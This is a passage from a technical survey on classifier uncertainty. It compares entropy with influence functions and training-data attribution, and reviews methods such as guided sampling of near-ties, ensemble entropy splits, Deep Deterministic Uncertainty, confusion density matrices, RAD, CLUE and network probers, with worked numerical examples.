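Logistic regression is simple enough to work through exactly. It gives class 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ·x)), and the label y is 1 or 0. The slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds θ·x is p − y, and the slope of p is p(1 − p). By the chain rule, a single example therefore has

- gradient: (p − y) x
- curvature: p(1 − p) x xᵀ

Suppose the label is unknown, and we draw it from the classifier's posterior. With probability p the label is 1 and the squared error is (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − p the label is 0 and the squared error is p². The expected squared error is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The expected squared gradient is then p(1 − p) times the squared length of x. The table sets the length of x to 1.

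| Top probability | Entropy (nats) | Expected squared gradient | Gradient if the predicted class is right | Gradient if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

When the label is unknown, a tied prediction has the largest expected squared gradient, 25 times that of a prediction made with 99% confidence. But a confident prediction that turns out to be wrong has nearly twice the gradient of a tie. The expected squared gradient is low for confident predictions only because a well-calibrated classifier rarely gets them wrong.

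A tie between 1 and 7 can even have no influence. If its label is also half 1 and half 7, like the labels Weiss and colleagues give their ambiguous digits, the prediction matches the label and the gradient is zero.

With more than two classes, the expected squared gradient with respect to the logits is 1 − Σp². An even split between two digits gives 0.50, but a prediction of 0.86 for one digit, with the rest spread evenly over the other nine, gives only 0.26, even though its entropy is slightly higher.

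An example's influence also depends on the length of x. In the two-Gaussian example with m = 1, suppose the classifier learns a slope but no intercept. The gradient at x = 0 is then zero under either label, because the boundary stays at zero whatever the slope. The expected squared gradient peaks at x = ±1.2, where the top probability is 0.92.

With an intercept, boundary inputs do affect the parameters, but they are not the most influential. The expected squared change in the parameters, measured relative to the curvature H, is proportional to p(1 − p) xᵀH⁻¹x. This is 2.2 at the boundary, 2.6 at x = 0.75, 2.5 at x = 1 and 1.2 at x = 2. From the boundary to the center of class B, the expected influence hardly changes, while the entropy falls by almost half.

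### Outliers and wrong labels

The factor p − y gives high-loss training examples more influence, and Koh and Liang point out that outliers can therefore dominate a model's parameters. An outlier can also be influential because its x is unusually large, or because it lies in a direction where few other examples constrain the parameters.

The most influential training examples also tend to resemble one another. *DIVINE* (Bhatt, Chien and colleagues, 2021) therefore chooses a set of examples that maximizes total influence plus a bonus for variety. On pictures of clothing, giving up 10% of the influence increased its measure of variety by 50%. In a toy example with six points, the point with the most influence on the loss was an outlier that the classifier got right, even though the classifier got another point wrong.

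Highly influential points can be poor guides to the decision boundary. Bhatt and colleagues showed 20 people points from a two-dimensional dataset, colored by predicted class, and asked them to draw the boundary. They scored each drawing by its cosine similarity to the true boundary, which is 1 when the directions match. With ten points, the average score was 0.39 for the most influential points, 0.33 for random points and 0.99 for a varied set. Only ten of the 20 people saw ten points, and the true boundary was straight, so the result may not carry over to images.

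A point's influence also depends on the outcome being measured. When Bhatt and colleagues estimated each point's effect on fairness instead of loss, removing the most harmful 10% of points from a criminal justice dataset cut the differences in accuracy between two groups by almost 70%, while overall accuracy fell by only 2%. The class posterior alone cannot identify such points, because it contains no information about the groups.

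Other work also supports the idea that ambiguous examples are influential. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) say that mislabeled and ambiguous training examples tend to appear among the explanations for any prediction, because they help form the decision boundary. Their method, AIDE, explains a prediction by picking training examples that strongly influence it, resemble the input and differ from one another. It groups these examples by label and by whether they support or oppose the prediction. For an ambiguous input, it shows supporting examples with the predicted label and opposing examples with the other label.

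In one experiment, researchers planted rules in a collection of text messages labeled as spam or not. For one rule, they added 110 French messages and labeled 88 as spam and 22 as ordinary. After retraining, the added messages had a strong effect on similar messages and little on the rest. The average log-likelihood rose from −5.87 to −0.42 for messages covered by the rule, but only from −9.4 to −9.2 for other messages.

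The researchers then checked whether explanations for French test messages included the planted messages. The table gives the share of supporting examples that followed the rule and the share of opposing examples that broke it. RelatIF is a variant of influence functions that penalizes high-loss training examples to keep outliers out of explanations.

| Method | Supporting examples that followed the rule | Opposing examples that broke the rule |
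|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 90% |
| Plain influence functions | 93% | 91% |
| RelatIF | 59% | 25% |

RelatIF did badly because the labels of the 22 ordinary messages contradict those of the other 88, which gives the 22 a high loss. A filter against outliers can therefore remove the examples that explain an ambiguous case. But these messages were influential because their labels conflicted, and the experiment doesn't show that an unlabeled near-tie would also be influential.

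Entropy is a fair stand-in for influence when the labels are still unknown, the classifier is well calibrated, and the inputs have similar lengths and are about equally well represented in the training data. Active learning often comes close to meeting these conditions. Entropy is a poor way to find mislabeled examples, confident mistakes or outliers, because these can have a large influence at any distance from the decision boundary.

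### How reliable are influence estimates?

The formula can be inaccurate even for logistic regression. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that it often underestimates the effect of removing examples when the model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more. One of their datasets had 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, with 2,048 features each. Their correction divides an example's estimated effect by 1 − h, where

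h = p(1 − p) xᵀH⁻¹x

and H is now the sum over the training examples instead of the average. If xᵀH⁻¹x is 2, the correction doubles the estimate for a tie but raises it by only 22% at p = 0.9 and 2% at p = 0.99. For a given value of xᵀH⁻¹x, the uncorrected formula therefore underestimates boundary examples the most. For a generated example, which one adds instead of removing, the same algebra gives a divisor of 1 + h, so the uncorrected formula overestimates the effect.

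Neural networks add further problems. The formula assumes that training has reached an optimum and that retraining would start from the final parameters instead of from scratch. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) identifies both assumptions as large sources of error. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) obtained much more accurate estimates with a formula that matched the optimizer used in training.

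Retraining is not a perfect check either, because two runs on the same data can give different predictions. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), the estimated and actual effects of removing single examples were almost uncorrelated until the researchers averaged over many runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that the influence scores also contain random noise, and that researchers commonly average several sets of them. Another option is to fix the starting point and the order of the data, as *MathaMAGICal* (2026) does, so that only the choice of examples can change the result. The measured influence then applies to that particular run.

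In November 2026, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested in *Under the Influence* whether influence estimates find the right kind of training example. They trained small language models with and without the sentences containing a chosen grammatical construction or fact. They then took test cases that only the model trained on all the data got right, and checked whether the estimates pointed to the sentences withheld from the other model.

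For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the construction. The highest share was 30% for pronouns such as "himself" and 35% for facts. A keyword search scored 100% on the pronouns. Many of the other high-ranked sentences were indirectly relevant, so the estimates can suggest what kind of data matters. But they seem too rough to determine which of two generated near-ties is more influential.

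These estimates all need the classifier's gradients and training data, so they can't be computed for a classifier that one can only query. Someone who can retrain the classifier could add groups of labeled near-ties, random images and confident mistakes, each in a separate set of runs, and compare how much the predictions change. Groups are better than single images because their effects are easier to distinguish from the noise. Moturu and colleagues ran similar training experiments, but they measured accuracy, which an influential example can lower as easily as raise.

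### Influential or easily influenced?

The evidence that low-confidence examples are easily influenced is stronger than the evidence that they are influential. If the parameters of a logistic regression model change by a small amount Δθ, the probability p for an input x changes by about p(1 − p)(x·Δθ), which is largest when p is 0.5. Raising the log-odds by 0.4 moves a probability of 0.5 to 0.60, but moves 0.99 only to 0.993. Lowering them by 0.4 moves 0.99 to 0.985. The example at 0.5 starts tied between the two classes, so the direction of the shift determines its predicted class.

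Nematov and colleagues compared AIDE with Datamodels, a method that trains many models on random subsets of the data. For mislabeled or ambiguous inputs, about 20% of those models predicted a different class from the model under study. The prediction for such an input depends heavily on which examples are in the training set, even if the input itself would have little effect on training.

### From a question to a sampler

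Kıral, Aydın and Birbil (2025), in *Guided Data Generation for Understanding Model Behavior*, search for both uncertain and easily influenced inputs with one method. They translate a question about a model into a probing function G(x), which is low for inputs that answer the question. They then sample from the Gibbs distribution

p*(x) ∝ exp(−G(x)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strictly the samples must fit the question. With τ = 1, an input whose G is 2 units higher is about seven times less likely to appear. The sampler is the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which takes noisy steps down the gradient of G and accepts or rejects each one.

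| Question | When G is low | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs have an uncertain prediction? ("prediction-risky") | The probability is close to 0.5, or the class entropy is high | Credit applications |
| Which predictions would a small change in the parameters reverse? ("parameter-sensitive") | Slightly altered copies of the model disagree with the original | Credit applications |
| Where do two models disagree? | Their predictions differ | House prices, credit applications, digits |
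| What would reverse this prediction? | The model predicts the other class, and the input is close to the original | Census records |

An extra term in G can keep the samples close to a chosen input. For one woman from Latin America in the census data, most samples with the opposite income prediction were men from Western Europe. This suggested a possible bias that was hard to see in the model's coefficients, which were −1.375 for women and −1.243 for men. For a man from Latin America whom the model predicted to earn more than $50,000, the samples instead had a lower age, less education and fewer working hours.

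The comparisons between models show how the method finds rare cases. Two credit models agreed on 94.5% of test applications but disagreed on every generated one. Two house-price models' predictions differed most for houses with many bathrooms and stories. For digits, the researchers sampled the latent codes of a VAE and produced shapeless figures that one network classified as 0 and another as 1.

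They also generated images that a photograph classifier labels as goldfish. The images consistently contained orange, so the researchers changed the colors of real goldfish photographs to test whether the classifier relied on orange. This is a good use of generated examples because the test does not depend on the generator.

### The credit experiment

For the main test of uncertain inputs, Kıral and colleagues trained a small neural network to classify applicants for home equity credit as good or bad risks, using 10,459 applications with 23 features each. They then used the sampler to generate 500 applicants meant to lie near the decision boundary. The network's predicted probability of bad risk averaged 0.525 for these applicants, with a standard deviation of 0.017, so they were close to it.

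They then generated 500 parameter-sensitive applicants by adding Gaussian noise to the network's parameters. The prediction-risky and parameter-sensitive applicants had similar distributions for the total number of accounts and the average time accounts had been on file. But the number of credit checks in the past six months was mostly low for the prediction-risky applicants and varied widely for the parameter-sensitive ones.

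Kıral and colleagues say that parameter-sensitive inputs may lie anywhere in the input space. Logistic regression suggests a more limited claim, that they can lie well away from the boundary, but mainly when their feature values are large. If each weight receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the log-odds of an input x change by about 0.1 times the length of x. An input on the boundary changes class half the time, whatever its length. An input with a top probability of 0.9 changes class about 14% of the time if its length is 20, but only about once in 180,000 tries if its length is 5. This effect of length may partly explain the wider spread of credit checks.

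Random noise also changes the parameters differently from new training data. Adding an example z moves them along H⁻¹∇L(z), which may be nothing like a random direction. Parameter-sensitive samples show which predictions change easily under noise, but not which ones a realistic change to the training set would reverse.

### Do long credit histories confuse the model?

The generated near-ties had credit histories concentrated around 400 months (33 years), while those of the real applicants varied much more. Kıral and colleagues conclude that the model associates long histories with greater uncertainty. But that conclusion depends on what share of applicants with long histories are near-ties, and the samples only show what share of near-ties have long histories.

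A long history can be common among near-ties without making the classifier uncertain. Suppose every 100 months of history lowers the log-odds of being a bad risk by 1, so that a longer history always pushes the prediction toward "good". If an applicant's other features add up to log-odds of +4, a history of 400 months produces a tie. If they add up to +1.5, the tie comes at 150 months, and at 400 months the model gives a 92% probability that the applicant is a good risk. A sampler that gives its applicants unusually bad values for the other features would still find its ties at 400 months.

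The credit sampler could produce such applicants because it did not weight inputs by data density. It only kept each feature within its observed range, so it could combine values that rarely or never occur together. Kıral and colleagues acknowledge that hidden constraints among the features may make the samples unrepresentative. Using a VAE for images helps only partly, because the target distribution omits the density of the latent codes, which Booth and colleagues include.

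In their exact solution for linear regression, Kıral and colleagues average G over every plausible set of parameters, which keeps the samples near the data because predictions far from it are uncertain. With a single set of parameters, that effect disappears and the distribution extends without limit in every direction that leaves the prediction unchanged. The credit network was a single trained model, so nothing comparable kept its samples near real applicants.

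The sharp peak may also mean that the sampler had not explored enough. Requiring a near-tie is only one constraint on 23 features, so without a density term the samples would normally spread across much of each feature's range, but on many features they varied much less than the real data. They also lay mostly on one side of the boundary. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, about 93% are above 0.5, although a probing function that rewards only closeness to 0.5 should produce samples on both sides about equally often. Running several chains that start from different applicants would show whether the peak at 400 months is stable.

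A more direct test is to run the network on the real applications and plot the average entropy against the length of the credit history. If Kıral and colleagues are right, the entropy should rise for longer histories. The real data may also contain many near-ties. If the two risk classes overlap as much as the two Gaussians with m = 1, about 510 of the 10,459 applicants would have both probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55, roughly as many as the researchers generated.

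## What do the examples reveal about a classifier's uncertain regions?

A set of near-ties shows where a classifier is unsure, but the same probabilities can have different causes, and each calls for a different response:

- The input is ambiguous, so the sensible response is to accept the doubt or redefine the classes.
- The input is unfamiliar, so labeling similar inputs and retraining should help.
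- The model is weak in that region. The classes there are distinct and the training data cover them, but the classifier has not learned the difference. A more flexible model or better features may help.

Entropy doesn't distinguish between these causes of uncertainty. In the two-Gaussian examples with m = 3, it is 0.69 nats in all three cases: at x = 0, where the input is ambiguous; at (0, 10) in the two-variable version, which is far from nearly all the data; and at x = 1 for a classifier that wrongly puts its boundary there, although the input almost certainly belongs to class B.

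### Splitting the entropy across several models

One way to look for the cause is to train several models on the same data and compare their predictions. The models should agree that an ambiguous input is ambiguous, but they may extrapolate differently to an unfamiliar one. Suppose M models return the class probabilities p₁ to p_M, with average p̄. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the standard split:

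H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + I

H(p̄) is the total entropy. The sum is the expected entropy, which is the average of the models' own entropies. I is the mutual information, which measures how much the models disagree. Researchers often call the expected entropy "aleatoric" uncertainty and the mutual information "epistemic" uncertainty. With two models and two classes:

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
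|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.611 | 0.509 | 0.102 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

When two models are each unsure, all of the total entropy is expected entropy, which suggests that the input is ambiguous. If the models are instead confident in opposite classes, the total entropy is the same, but nearly all of it is mutual information, which suggests an unfamiliar input or a weak model.

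When the models confidently disagree, each has an entropy of only 0.056 nats, so searching for one model's near-ties would miss this input. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch et al., 2021) proves a general version of this. If two inputs have the same total entropy, at least one model must have lower entropy on the input with more mutual information. More mutual information leaves a lower average entropy across the models, and the average can be lower only if at least one model's entropy is lower.

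Five networks trained on a single input variable illustrate the problem. All five had high entropy where the training labels were mixed. In a gap that the training data did not cover, a single network's entropy could be anywhere from low to high. The total entropy of the five networks was high both in the gap and where the labels were mixed, while the mutual information was high only in the gap. Inputs for which one classifier gives nearly equal class probabilities are therefore a reasonable guide to ambiguous inputs, but they include unfamiliar inputs only haphazardly.

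### How far can the split be trusted?

The equation is exact, but its two parts may not correspond to two separate causes. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, trained five models on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 and 20% pictures of house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but their mutual information was not systematically higher than that of the photographs. Average mutual information also rose with expected entropy across the test images, so high mutual information may partly reflect ambiguity.

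Aldomà and colleagues also point out that mutual information cannot exceed log M, or 1.61 nats for five models, so inputs with very different degrees of unfamiliarity can get similar scores. This limit seems the lesser problem, because five models reach it only if each rules out every class that the others consider possible. The more serious problem is that mutual information is zero when all the models extrapolate in the same way, however wrong they are. In the table above, two models that both return (0.99, 0.01) produce the same score whether the input is a clear digit or a shoe.

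Mutual information also faces theoretical objections. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a 2023 proof that mutual information is not always highest under complete ignorance, and 2025 work in which existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty became almost useless once the data contained real ambiguity. But *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that mutual information has worked well in active learning and in detecting unfamiliar inputs and errors, though it accepts that the two kinds of uncertainty are often hard to separate.

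The split also requires several models trained on the same data, so someone who can only query one finished classifier can't make it. Even someone with the training data learns about models like the probed classifier rather than that classifier itself, and the probed classifier may be the one that is confidently wrong.

### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti and colleagues get two separate readings from a single network, one for ambiguity and one for unfamiliarity. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, works as follows:

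1. Train a classifier with residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward, and spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer can stretch the differences between inputs.
2. Record the network's internal features for every training input, taken from its last convolutional layer, and fit one Gaussian distribution to the features of each class.
3. For a new input, calculate the density of its features, summed over the classes, and the entropy of the softmax probabilities.

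The first step is to check the input's density. If it is low, the input is unfamiliar and its entropy is not very informative. If the density is high, high entropy indicates an ambiguous input and low entropy a clear one. However, a weak region would also have high density and high entropy. In the example with the boundary wrongly at x = 1, this method would label the tie there ambiguous.

The main test used Dirty-MNIST, which adds artificial digits with several plausible labels to the ordinary MNIST digits. The unfamiliar inputs were pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The table gives the area under the curve, which is the probability that a score ranks a random clothing picture as more unfamiliar than a random digit (guessing would give 50%).

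| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| VGG-16 | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 83.0% | 99.9% |

Entropy was about equally bad at separating clothing from ambiguous digits for all three networks, because many pictures of clothing had the same entropy as ambiguous digits. Density separated the two almost perfectly, but only for the network trained as described above. The other networks had what Mukhoti and colleagues call feature collapse. A network can discard whatever does not help it tell digits apart, so a shirt may end up with much the same features as a digit.

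This test favors density, since clothing looks nothing like digits and the ambiguous digits were included to make entropy less reliable. Density scored 91.3% at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from those in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, while an ordinary network's entropy scored 89.4%. The hardest test used ImageNet-O, which contains difficult photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The best density score was 63%, and entropy was no better than guessing. Density is a useful filter, but it can miss unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones.

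The two readings also changed roughly as expected with more training data. When the researchers increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 10% of the images to all of them, the average feature density of the test images rose. The average mutual information of a five-model ensemble fell from 0.46 to 0.05, while a single network's average entropy fell only from 0.32 to 0.27. Someone who can retrain the probed classifier could use the same check on generated near-ties. If the near-ties remain after the classifier is trained on many more relevant examples, they are probably ambiguous, or the classifier is too limited to separate the classes.

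In another experiment, the researchers chose digits to label from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Selecting by softmax entropy never got the classifier much beyond 50% accuracy, while selecting by low feature density reached 70% with 240 labeled digits. Mutual information also did much better than softmax entropy, which is evidence that it can work even when most of the pool is ambiguous.

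The Gaussians can also provide class probabilities, as in a generative classifier, but these are less trustworthy than the softmax probabilities. On CIFAR-10, both were about 96% accurate, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.1% for the Gaussians and 2.2% for the softmax. This supports using one model for the density and another for the class probabilities, as Booth and colleagues do.

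### The confusion density matrix

Neither the entropy split nor Deep Deterministic Uncertainty has a separate category for weak regions. Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, add one by looking at the classifier's past mistakes. They start with a similarity function, κ, which is large when two inputs have similar features inside the classifier. The density of an input x relative to a set of examples D is its average similarity to them:

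p(x | D) = (1/|D|) Σ κ(g(x), g(x′)), summed over the examples x′ in D

Here g(x) stands for the features of x. An input counts as out-of-distribution if its density relative to the training set is lower than that of every training example.

For the other groups, they sort a labeled validation set by true class and predicted class, as in an ordinary confusion matrix. The entry P(c, k) is the density of x relative to the validation examples that belong to class c and that the classifier assigned to class k. If the classifier predicts class k for x itself, the two scores are

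boundary score = Σ P(c, c), summed over every class c other than k

misclassification score = Σ P(c, k), summed over every class c other than k

Suppose the classifier labels an image as a 7. The boundary score is high if the image resembles 1s that the classifier labeled correctly. The misclassification score is high if the image resembles 1s that the classifier labeled as 7s. An image can score high on both.

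Sun and colleagues tested the sorting on Dirty-MNIST and on a similar dataset they made from CIFAR-10, which used blended images as boundary cases and digits as unfamiliar inputs. The table gives the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of flagged examples that belong in a group with the share of the group that the method found.

| Group | Dirty-MNIST | Dirty-CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
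| Out-of-distribution | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Boundary | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| High misclassification | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The misclassification score is the most interesting of these for probing but also the least reliable. In the Dirty-MNIST test, half the examples were misclassified. The method found 93% of them, and 92% of the examples it flagged were errors, which implies that it also flagged about 8% of the correctly classified examples. If the classifier got only 5% of its inputs wrong, and the method still flagged the same shares of misclassified and correctly classified examples, only about 37% of the flagged examples would be errors.

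Rare mistakes can distort the score further. Each entry of the matrix is an average over its own validation examples, so a single 1 mistaken for a 7 counts as much as a hundred 4s mistaken for 9s. If that example is mislabeled, it can make a whole neighborhood look weak. Checking the labels of the validation errors first would reduce this risk.

The boundary group also mixes two causes. The test counted all the artificially blended digits as boundary cases, but a clear digit near a misplaced boundary would also get a high boundary score. A person still has to look at the image to apply Weiss and colleagues' distinction between ambiguity in the task and the position of a classifier's boundary.

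Training a new model can show whether a classifier is weak in a particular region. Sun and colleagues took the examples that were in both the boundary and misclassification groups, which were usually the hardest to classify. They then trained a new model on only the training examples most similar to these. Accuracy on the hard examples rose until the training set became too small. Ambiguous inputs should benefit much less, because no model can determine their labels.

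They also used the groups to compare ways of measuring uncertainty. Nearly all of the 5% of Dirty-MNIST test inputs on which an ensemble was most uncertain were pictures of clothing. Switching off random neurons and measuring how much the predictions varied gave a very different list, and some of the clothing was even among the most certain inputs. A conclusion such as "this classifier is mostly unsure about unfamiliar inputs" may therefore depend more on the uncertainty score than on the classifier.

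### Robust Ambiguity Detection

In *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency*, Singh, Keane and Pakrashi (2026) propose sorting predictions by how they change when the model or the input changes slightly. For each input, they create a neighborhood of 100 points by moving it partway toward nearby training examples. They then train 25 similar models on random resamples of the training data and record the class each model predicts for each point.

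The resulting table of 2,500 predictions gives two scores. Model-space consistency measures how well the models agree with one another, and feature-space consistency measures how steadily each model predicts the same class across the neighborhood. Both use a standard coefficient of agreement,

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

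Suppose 13 of 25 models predict "accept" for all 100 points and the other 12 predict "reject". Two randomly chosen models agree 48% of the time, and chance agreement is about 50%, so model-space consistency is about −0.04. Each model makes the same prediction for every point, so feature-space consistency is 1. If all 25 models instead predict "accept" for the same 50 points and "reject" for the other 50, model-space consistency is 1 and feature-space consistency is about 0.

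| Models agree with one another | Each model is steady nearby | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The prediction is robust |
| No | Yes | The models put their boundaries in different places |
| Yes | No | The input lies on a boundary that the models share |
| No | No | Both problems are present |

In the experiments, which used decision trees, predictions in the robust group were 91% accurate on average, while those in the other groups were close to chance. The scores therefore identify unreliable predictions well, but they are less convincing as a diagnosis of the cause. Singh and colleagues attribute disagreement between steady models to uncertainty about which model is right, which more labeled data should reduce. But when they made two ring-shaped classes overlap more, many points moved into the group where steady models disagree. The overlap made the class of those points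 ambiguous, so more labels would not settle it. The trees probably disagreed because they were trained on different resamples and fit different noise.

Agreement can also be misleading when a class is rare. For wines rated from 3 to 9, the trees agreed about the extreme scores and disagreed about 5, 6 and 7. Singh and colleagues plausibly suggest that the middle scores are subjective, but extreme scores are also rare in this dataset, and trees that almost never predict a 9 will agree that a wine is not a 9.

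The researchers also tested the method by withholding the least reliable predictions first and measuring accuracy on the rest. Their ranking beat the entropy of a single tree on all 17 real datasets, but its overall advantage over a count of how often the 25 trees agree was not statistically significant. On MNIST, the agreement count did clearly better, scoring 0.965 against 0.910. A single tree's probabilities are crude, so the comparison with entropy may not carry over to a neural network.

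Sun and colleagues' method works better for finding unfamiliar inputs, because Robust Ambiguity Detection has no density score and puts an unfamiliar input in the robust group if the models extrapolate the same way. But part of Robust Ambiguity Detection needs only query access. A tester can create the neighborhood with a separate generator or a set of similar images, then check whether the probed classifier's prediction stays the same. This finds inputs near a boundary but doesn't show whether other models would put the boundary there.

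### Clustering near-ties into prototypes

Sorting the examples by cause still leaves the viewer to work out what the near-ties have in common. Gomes and colleagues group them automatically. After generating images with GASTeN and discarding those that are not close to a tie, they take four steps:

1. Run each image through the probed classifier and record the features in its second-to-last layer.
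2. Reduce those features to between 10 and 60 numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar images close together.
3. Divide the images into 3 to 15 clusters by fitting a mixture of Gaussians.
4. Show the medoid of each cluster, which is the image with the smallest total distance to the others in it.

In one example, a classifier distinguished 7s from 1s. The cluster medoids varied in slant, while a baseline selection included two nearly identical images and one that looked like noise. All the medoids lacked part of the 7's top bar. A map of pixel contributions showed that pixels in the upper corner and the middle line counted toward 7, while those in the center of the image counted toward 1.

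The missing bar describes this boundary clearly, but the images don't establish Gomes and colleagues' further conclusion that the classifier has difficulty learning that feature. Even with a perfect classifier, one would expect a short bar halfway between a 1 and a 7. A better test would be to gradually shorten the bar on real 7s and compare the point at which the classifier changes its prediction with the point at which people do.

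The clusters were only moderately distinct. The silhouette score, which is 1 for compact, well-separated clusters and about 0 for overlapping ones, ranged from 0.26 to 0.52 across 15 combinations of classifier and class pair. The 7s and 1s came from the combination with the best score, so they may make the clusters seem more distinct than they usually are. The automatic search for the number of clusters often chose 3 or 15, the limits of its range, so the data may have no natural number of groups. It is safer to treat the medoids as a varied selection than as a list of the classifier's distinct weaknesses. Showing each cluster's size and several of its members would show how well the medoid represents the cluster.

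*Interpretable Generative Stress Testing*, a later poster by Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues, gives two ways of describing such patterns in words. The first looks for subgroups of low-confidence images and describes them in text, but an image may belong to several subgroups, and the descriptions depend on the model that writes them. The second looks for visual concepts that lower confidence. This is harder when the cause is a missing feature, such as the bar of a 7, because the image has nothing to highlight. The poster lists as an open question whether boundary cases are unfamiliar, difficult, ambiguous or simply noisy.

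### Changing an example until the uncertainty falls

Another way to describe an uncertain example is to find a small change that makes the classifier confident. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, do this in the latent space of a VAE. They look for the code z that minimizes

H(f(G(z))) + λ · d(G(z), x₀)

where x₀ is the uncertain input, G is the VAE's decoder, f(G(z)) is the classifier's list of probabilities for the decoded image, and d measures how much the image has changed. The search starts from the code of x₀ and takes at most 35 gradient steps. The explanation is the difference between the new image and the original, with added strokes in one color and removed strokes in another.

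As in SINVAD, the VAE keeps the search among plausible images. In one example, a step in pixel space made the classifier confident but left the digit looking strange, while CLUE redrew the digit's lower part. For tabular data, CLUE reports which values changed, except for numerical features that moved by less than 15 percentile points.

An input near a tie between two classes can have opposite explanations. In the two-Gaussian example with m = 3 and λ = 0.5, a search from x = 0.1 moves to about 0.63, where class B has a probability of 0.98. A search from x = −0.1 moves to about −0.63, where class A has the same probability. For a digit that could be a 1 or a 7, lengthening the bar and removing it would both reduce the uncertainty. Antorán and colleagues therefore repeat the search from slightly different starting codes. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty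 Estimates* (2021) extends this approach with methods that explicitly search for different explanations and a method that summarizes the changes needed by a group of uncertain inputs.

The researchers also devised a way to check whether such a change removes real ambiguity or merely exploits a flaw in the classifier. They trained a separate generative model on real data and used it to create an artificial dataset, so they knew its true class probabilities. They trained a classifier on this dataset, generated explanations for its uncertain inputs, and measured whether the true entropy fell as well. The same design could test the sorting methods above, since it provides the correct answer for each input.

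CLUE can lower any differentiable measure of uncertainty, including mutual information. For an unfamiliar input, it tends to return the nearest familiar one. This can help if a digit has a stray mark, but if the input is a picture of a shoe, the nearest digit doesn't explain the uncertainty.

### Predicting mistakes from hidden features

In *Probing Network Decisions*, Joung, Lee and Choi (2025) predict whether the classifier is wrong instead of using entropy. They train a small network, called a prober, to label each of the classifier's decisions as a "hit" or a "miss". The prober's input is the classifier's hidden features just before the final layer. Once trained on labeled examples, the prober can be used on new images without labels.

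The researchers then adjusted the latent code of each flagged image to raise the prober's "hit" score. Among the MNIST digits the prober had labeled as misses, the classifier got 25% right before the change and 90% afterward. Of those it had originally misclassified, 87% moved to the correct class, even though the search did not use the true label. The strokes that changed are plausibly what had misled the classifier. However, the percentages would fit a sample of as few as 20 digits, and the researchers did not repeat this step on photographs.

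The prober's ability to find mistakes is harder to judge. Its area under the curve was 98% for digits but 84% to 86% for clothing and photographs. On clothing, it correctly judged 92.3% of the classifier's decisions, slightly less than the 92.9% it would have scored by always answering "hit". The images it flagged had higher entropy on average, and Joung and colleagues conclude that it detects the classifier's uncertainty. They report no detection score for entropy alone, so it is unclear how much the prober adds. It may have an advantage because it learns from labeled mistakes, some of which the classifier may have made with confidence.

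### What stays invisible

Searches for low-confidence examples cannot find confident errors far from any boundary. Suppose, in the two-Gaussian example with m = 3, one input in 1,000 belongs to an unusual subgroup of class A at x = 6. A classifier that has learned the usual boundary assigns this subgroup to class B with an entropy of about 10⁻¹⁴ nats. A ranking by entropy would put these errors at the bottom, and a sampler that targets ties between classes would avoid them.

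Sun and colleagues built a similar case, with a small cluster of each class on the wrong side of a straight boundary. Their misclassification score found both clusters, but only because the validation set contained labeled examples from them. An ensemble helps if its members disagree about the subgroup, and a density model helps if the subgroup is rare enough to stand out. Neither is certain to work. For example, one flow model, a type of density model, gave images of house numbers a higher density than the photographs it was trained on. Booth and colleagues searched for confident mistakes only in the class they left out of the generator.

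Finding no bad examples is weak evidence that a classifier has no serious faults. Even a fault that affects 2% of near-ties would be absent from a random set of 30 about 55% of the time. Ruling out a fault that affects at least 1% of near-ties, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 examples with no sign of it. These figures assume that the examples are drawn independently from the near-ties that occur in real use, and that the viewer always recognizes the fault. In practice the evidence is usually weaker, because successive samples from a Markov chain resemble one another and a generator may never produce the kind of image that causes trouble.

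Confident errors require a different search, because detecting them requires labels. For the subgroup at x = 6, it would take about 3,000 randomly chosen, labeled inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Deliberately collecting unusual members of each class could find the subgroup with far fewer inputs, but only if someone suspects that such a subgroup exists.

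## Do people see the same ambiguity, and do the examples help them?

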